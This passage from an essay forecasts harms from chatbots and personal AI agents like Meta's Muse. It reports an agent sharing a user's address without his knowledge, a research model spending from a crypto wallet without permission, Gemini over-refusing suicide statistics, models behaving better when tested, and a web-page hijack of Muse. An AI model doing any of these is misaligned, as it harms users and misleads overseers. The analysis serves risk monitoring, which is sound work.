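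A similar system for chatbots could accept reports from users, families, crisis lines, hospitals and coroners. Each report would need to give the date, the user's age, the product and how long they had used it. The date matters because a company can change the model suddenly, as the Tessa case showed.

Analysts could learn something even without knowing how many people use each chatbot. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention self-harm, compared with 200 of 10,000 reports about all the others:

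(60 / 1,000) ÷ (200 / 10,000) = 6% ÷ 2% = 3

Self-harm makes up three times as large a share of the reports about the first chatbot. Drug safety analysts use this kind of ratio to decide what to investigate. The ratio doesn't prove that the first chatbot causes more self-harm, because that chatbot may have more teenage users, or a news story may have prompted people to report self-harm.

Many harms would still go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before a case appears in a public incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If half of the cases that reach each step pass it, only one in 64 is recorded.

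The weakest step for chatbots is probably connecting the harm to AI. A patient's doctor has a record of the drugs they were prescribed, but not of their chatbot use. Hospitals and coroners could reduce this problem by routinely asking whether the person had discussed their distress with a chatbot.

### A forecast for Meta's Muse in 2027

Personal agents are a useful test because they are new and have almost no safety record. OpenAI's version, Dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta's Muse can also deal with strangers. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer the man's address and arranged a pickup, but he didn't realise that anyone was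 coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions.

Agents may also use money in ways their users didn't intend. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an internal OpenAI research model (not Dots) used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay for a test. The tokens had little real value, but an agent that did the same with a user's savings could cause serious harm.

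A first monitoring question might be how many people in the US and Canada who regularly use Muse with a connected account will permanently lose at least $100 in 2027 because of the agent's mistakes.

CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up accounts. Some will have lost interest, and many others may join. A reasonable forecast of exposure in 2027 is 5 million to 80 million regular users, with a central estimate of 20 million.

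There seem to be no published failure rates for Muse or Dots. Meta has described Muse's safeguards at length in Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, but a description can't replace a measurement. The harm rate therefore has to come from assumptions, and breaking it into parts makes them easier to challenge:

harm rate = risky actions per user per year × chance of a costly error × chance that nobody corrects it

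100 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

This estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the range is one user in 5,000 to one in 200. At the top of the range, 10 million users would suffer nearly 1,000 losses a week, which banks and journalists would probably notice soon.

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 20,000 people. Multiplying the two lowest estimates gives 1,000, and the two highest give 400,000, but both guesses are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor, the combined factor is:

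exp(√((ln 4)² + (ln 5)²)) ≈ 8.4

So the range is about 2,400 to 170,000 people. The same method gives a forecast for privacy, again with an assumed rate:

| Harm in 2027 | Assumed rate per user | Middle forecast | Range | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly mistake | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200 | 20,000 people | 2,400 to 170,000 | Loss of $100 to $5,000 |
| Agent gives private details to the wrong person | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400 | 10,000 people | 1,200 to 84,000 | Embarrassment to stalking |

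The financial harm looks modest on a national scale. Even 170,000 losses of $5,000 each would total $850 million. That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, a figure the Forecasting Research Institute cites.

The calculation is different for an attack on many users at once. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker into the virtual machine that runs a user's agent. In November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a way to reach private chats through a single malicious web page. Suppose there is a 3% chance that criminals exploit such a flaw in 2027 before Meta fixes it, and that they reach 3% of 20 million users. The expected number of victims is 18,000,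 similar to the number for costly mistakes. But this average combines a 97% chance of no victims with a 3% chance of 600,000, so a company would learn very little about the risk from a first year without an attack.

Deaths and serious injuries are even harder to forecast. An agent might send a dangerous stranger to someone's home or cancel an urgent medical appointment. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from one user in a billion to one in a million each year, which for 20 million users means anything from one case in 50 years to 20 a year. Because that range is thousandfold, a forecaster following the rule used by Mengesha and colleagues should decline to give a single number, but the lack of an estimate doesn't mean that no harm is expected.

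People will talk to Muse about more than errands. If its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning at the same rate as ChatGPT's, 20 million weekly users would include 30,000 who show such signs each week. A forecast that covered only lost money and leaked addresses would repeat the mistake of judging a product's risks only by its intended purpose.

Meta could improve these estimates a lot by auditing the accounts of 100,000 randomly chosen users for a year. Finding 20 costly mistakes would put the rate near the bottom of the range, and finding 500 would put it at the top. Changes to the product would also affect the forecast. If Muse had to ask before every payment, users would catch more errors, at least until they began approving payments out of habit. If Meta let it spend larger sums without asking, harm could become both more frequent and more severe.

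### What this procedure can miss

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better in tests than with real users. A forecaster who estimates a harm rate from simulated conversations should compare it with the rate in a random sample of real ones. If a chatbot fails in 2% of the simulations and 6% of similar real conversations, the simulations understate the failure rate by a factor of three.

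That comparison isn't always possible. Most companies don't let outsiders read users' conversations, and there are good reasons not to. Some people run models on their own computers, so no company can see the output. For these users, a forecaster may have to rely on surveys, which can't include anyone who has died.

The procedure also won't identify new ways in which AI causes harm, as Mengesha and colleagues write. To find them, a company could have staff spend some time reading randomly chosen complaints without first sorting them into categories. Crisis line workers might also notice a new pattern before it has a name.

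### The cost of overestimating harm

In October 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The evidence supported the warning, but the risk had risen only from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has cited an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pills did, so some women who stopped to be safe ended up in more danger.

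The comparison isn't perfect, because women could switch to another reliable contraceptive, whereas a lonely person who stops using a chatbot may have nobody else to talk to. Overreaction could therefore do more harm with chatbots. A headline that a chatbot "doubles the risk" of something would be equally unhelpful without the number of people affected.

Companies can also overreact. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which Google's Gemini was the least likely of the tested chatbots to answer questions about suicide, even requests for basic medical statistics. Ryan McBain, one of the researchers, said Google might have "gone overboard". A parent who wants to know whether a child's medicine raises the risk of suicide needs an answer, and so does someone trying to help a friend.

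Mengesha and colleagues write that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents. A forecaster could therefore pair each monitoring question about harm with one about prevented harm, such as how many users in crisis contact a friend or a doctor after a chatbot suggests it. Suppose a new safeguard cuts harmful replies from 8% of conversations about suicide to 4%, but also makes half of the users who have these conversations stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot. A forecaster who counted only harmful replies would report a 75% fall in harm without knowing what had happened to the users who stopped mentioning suicide.
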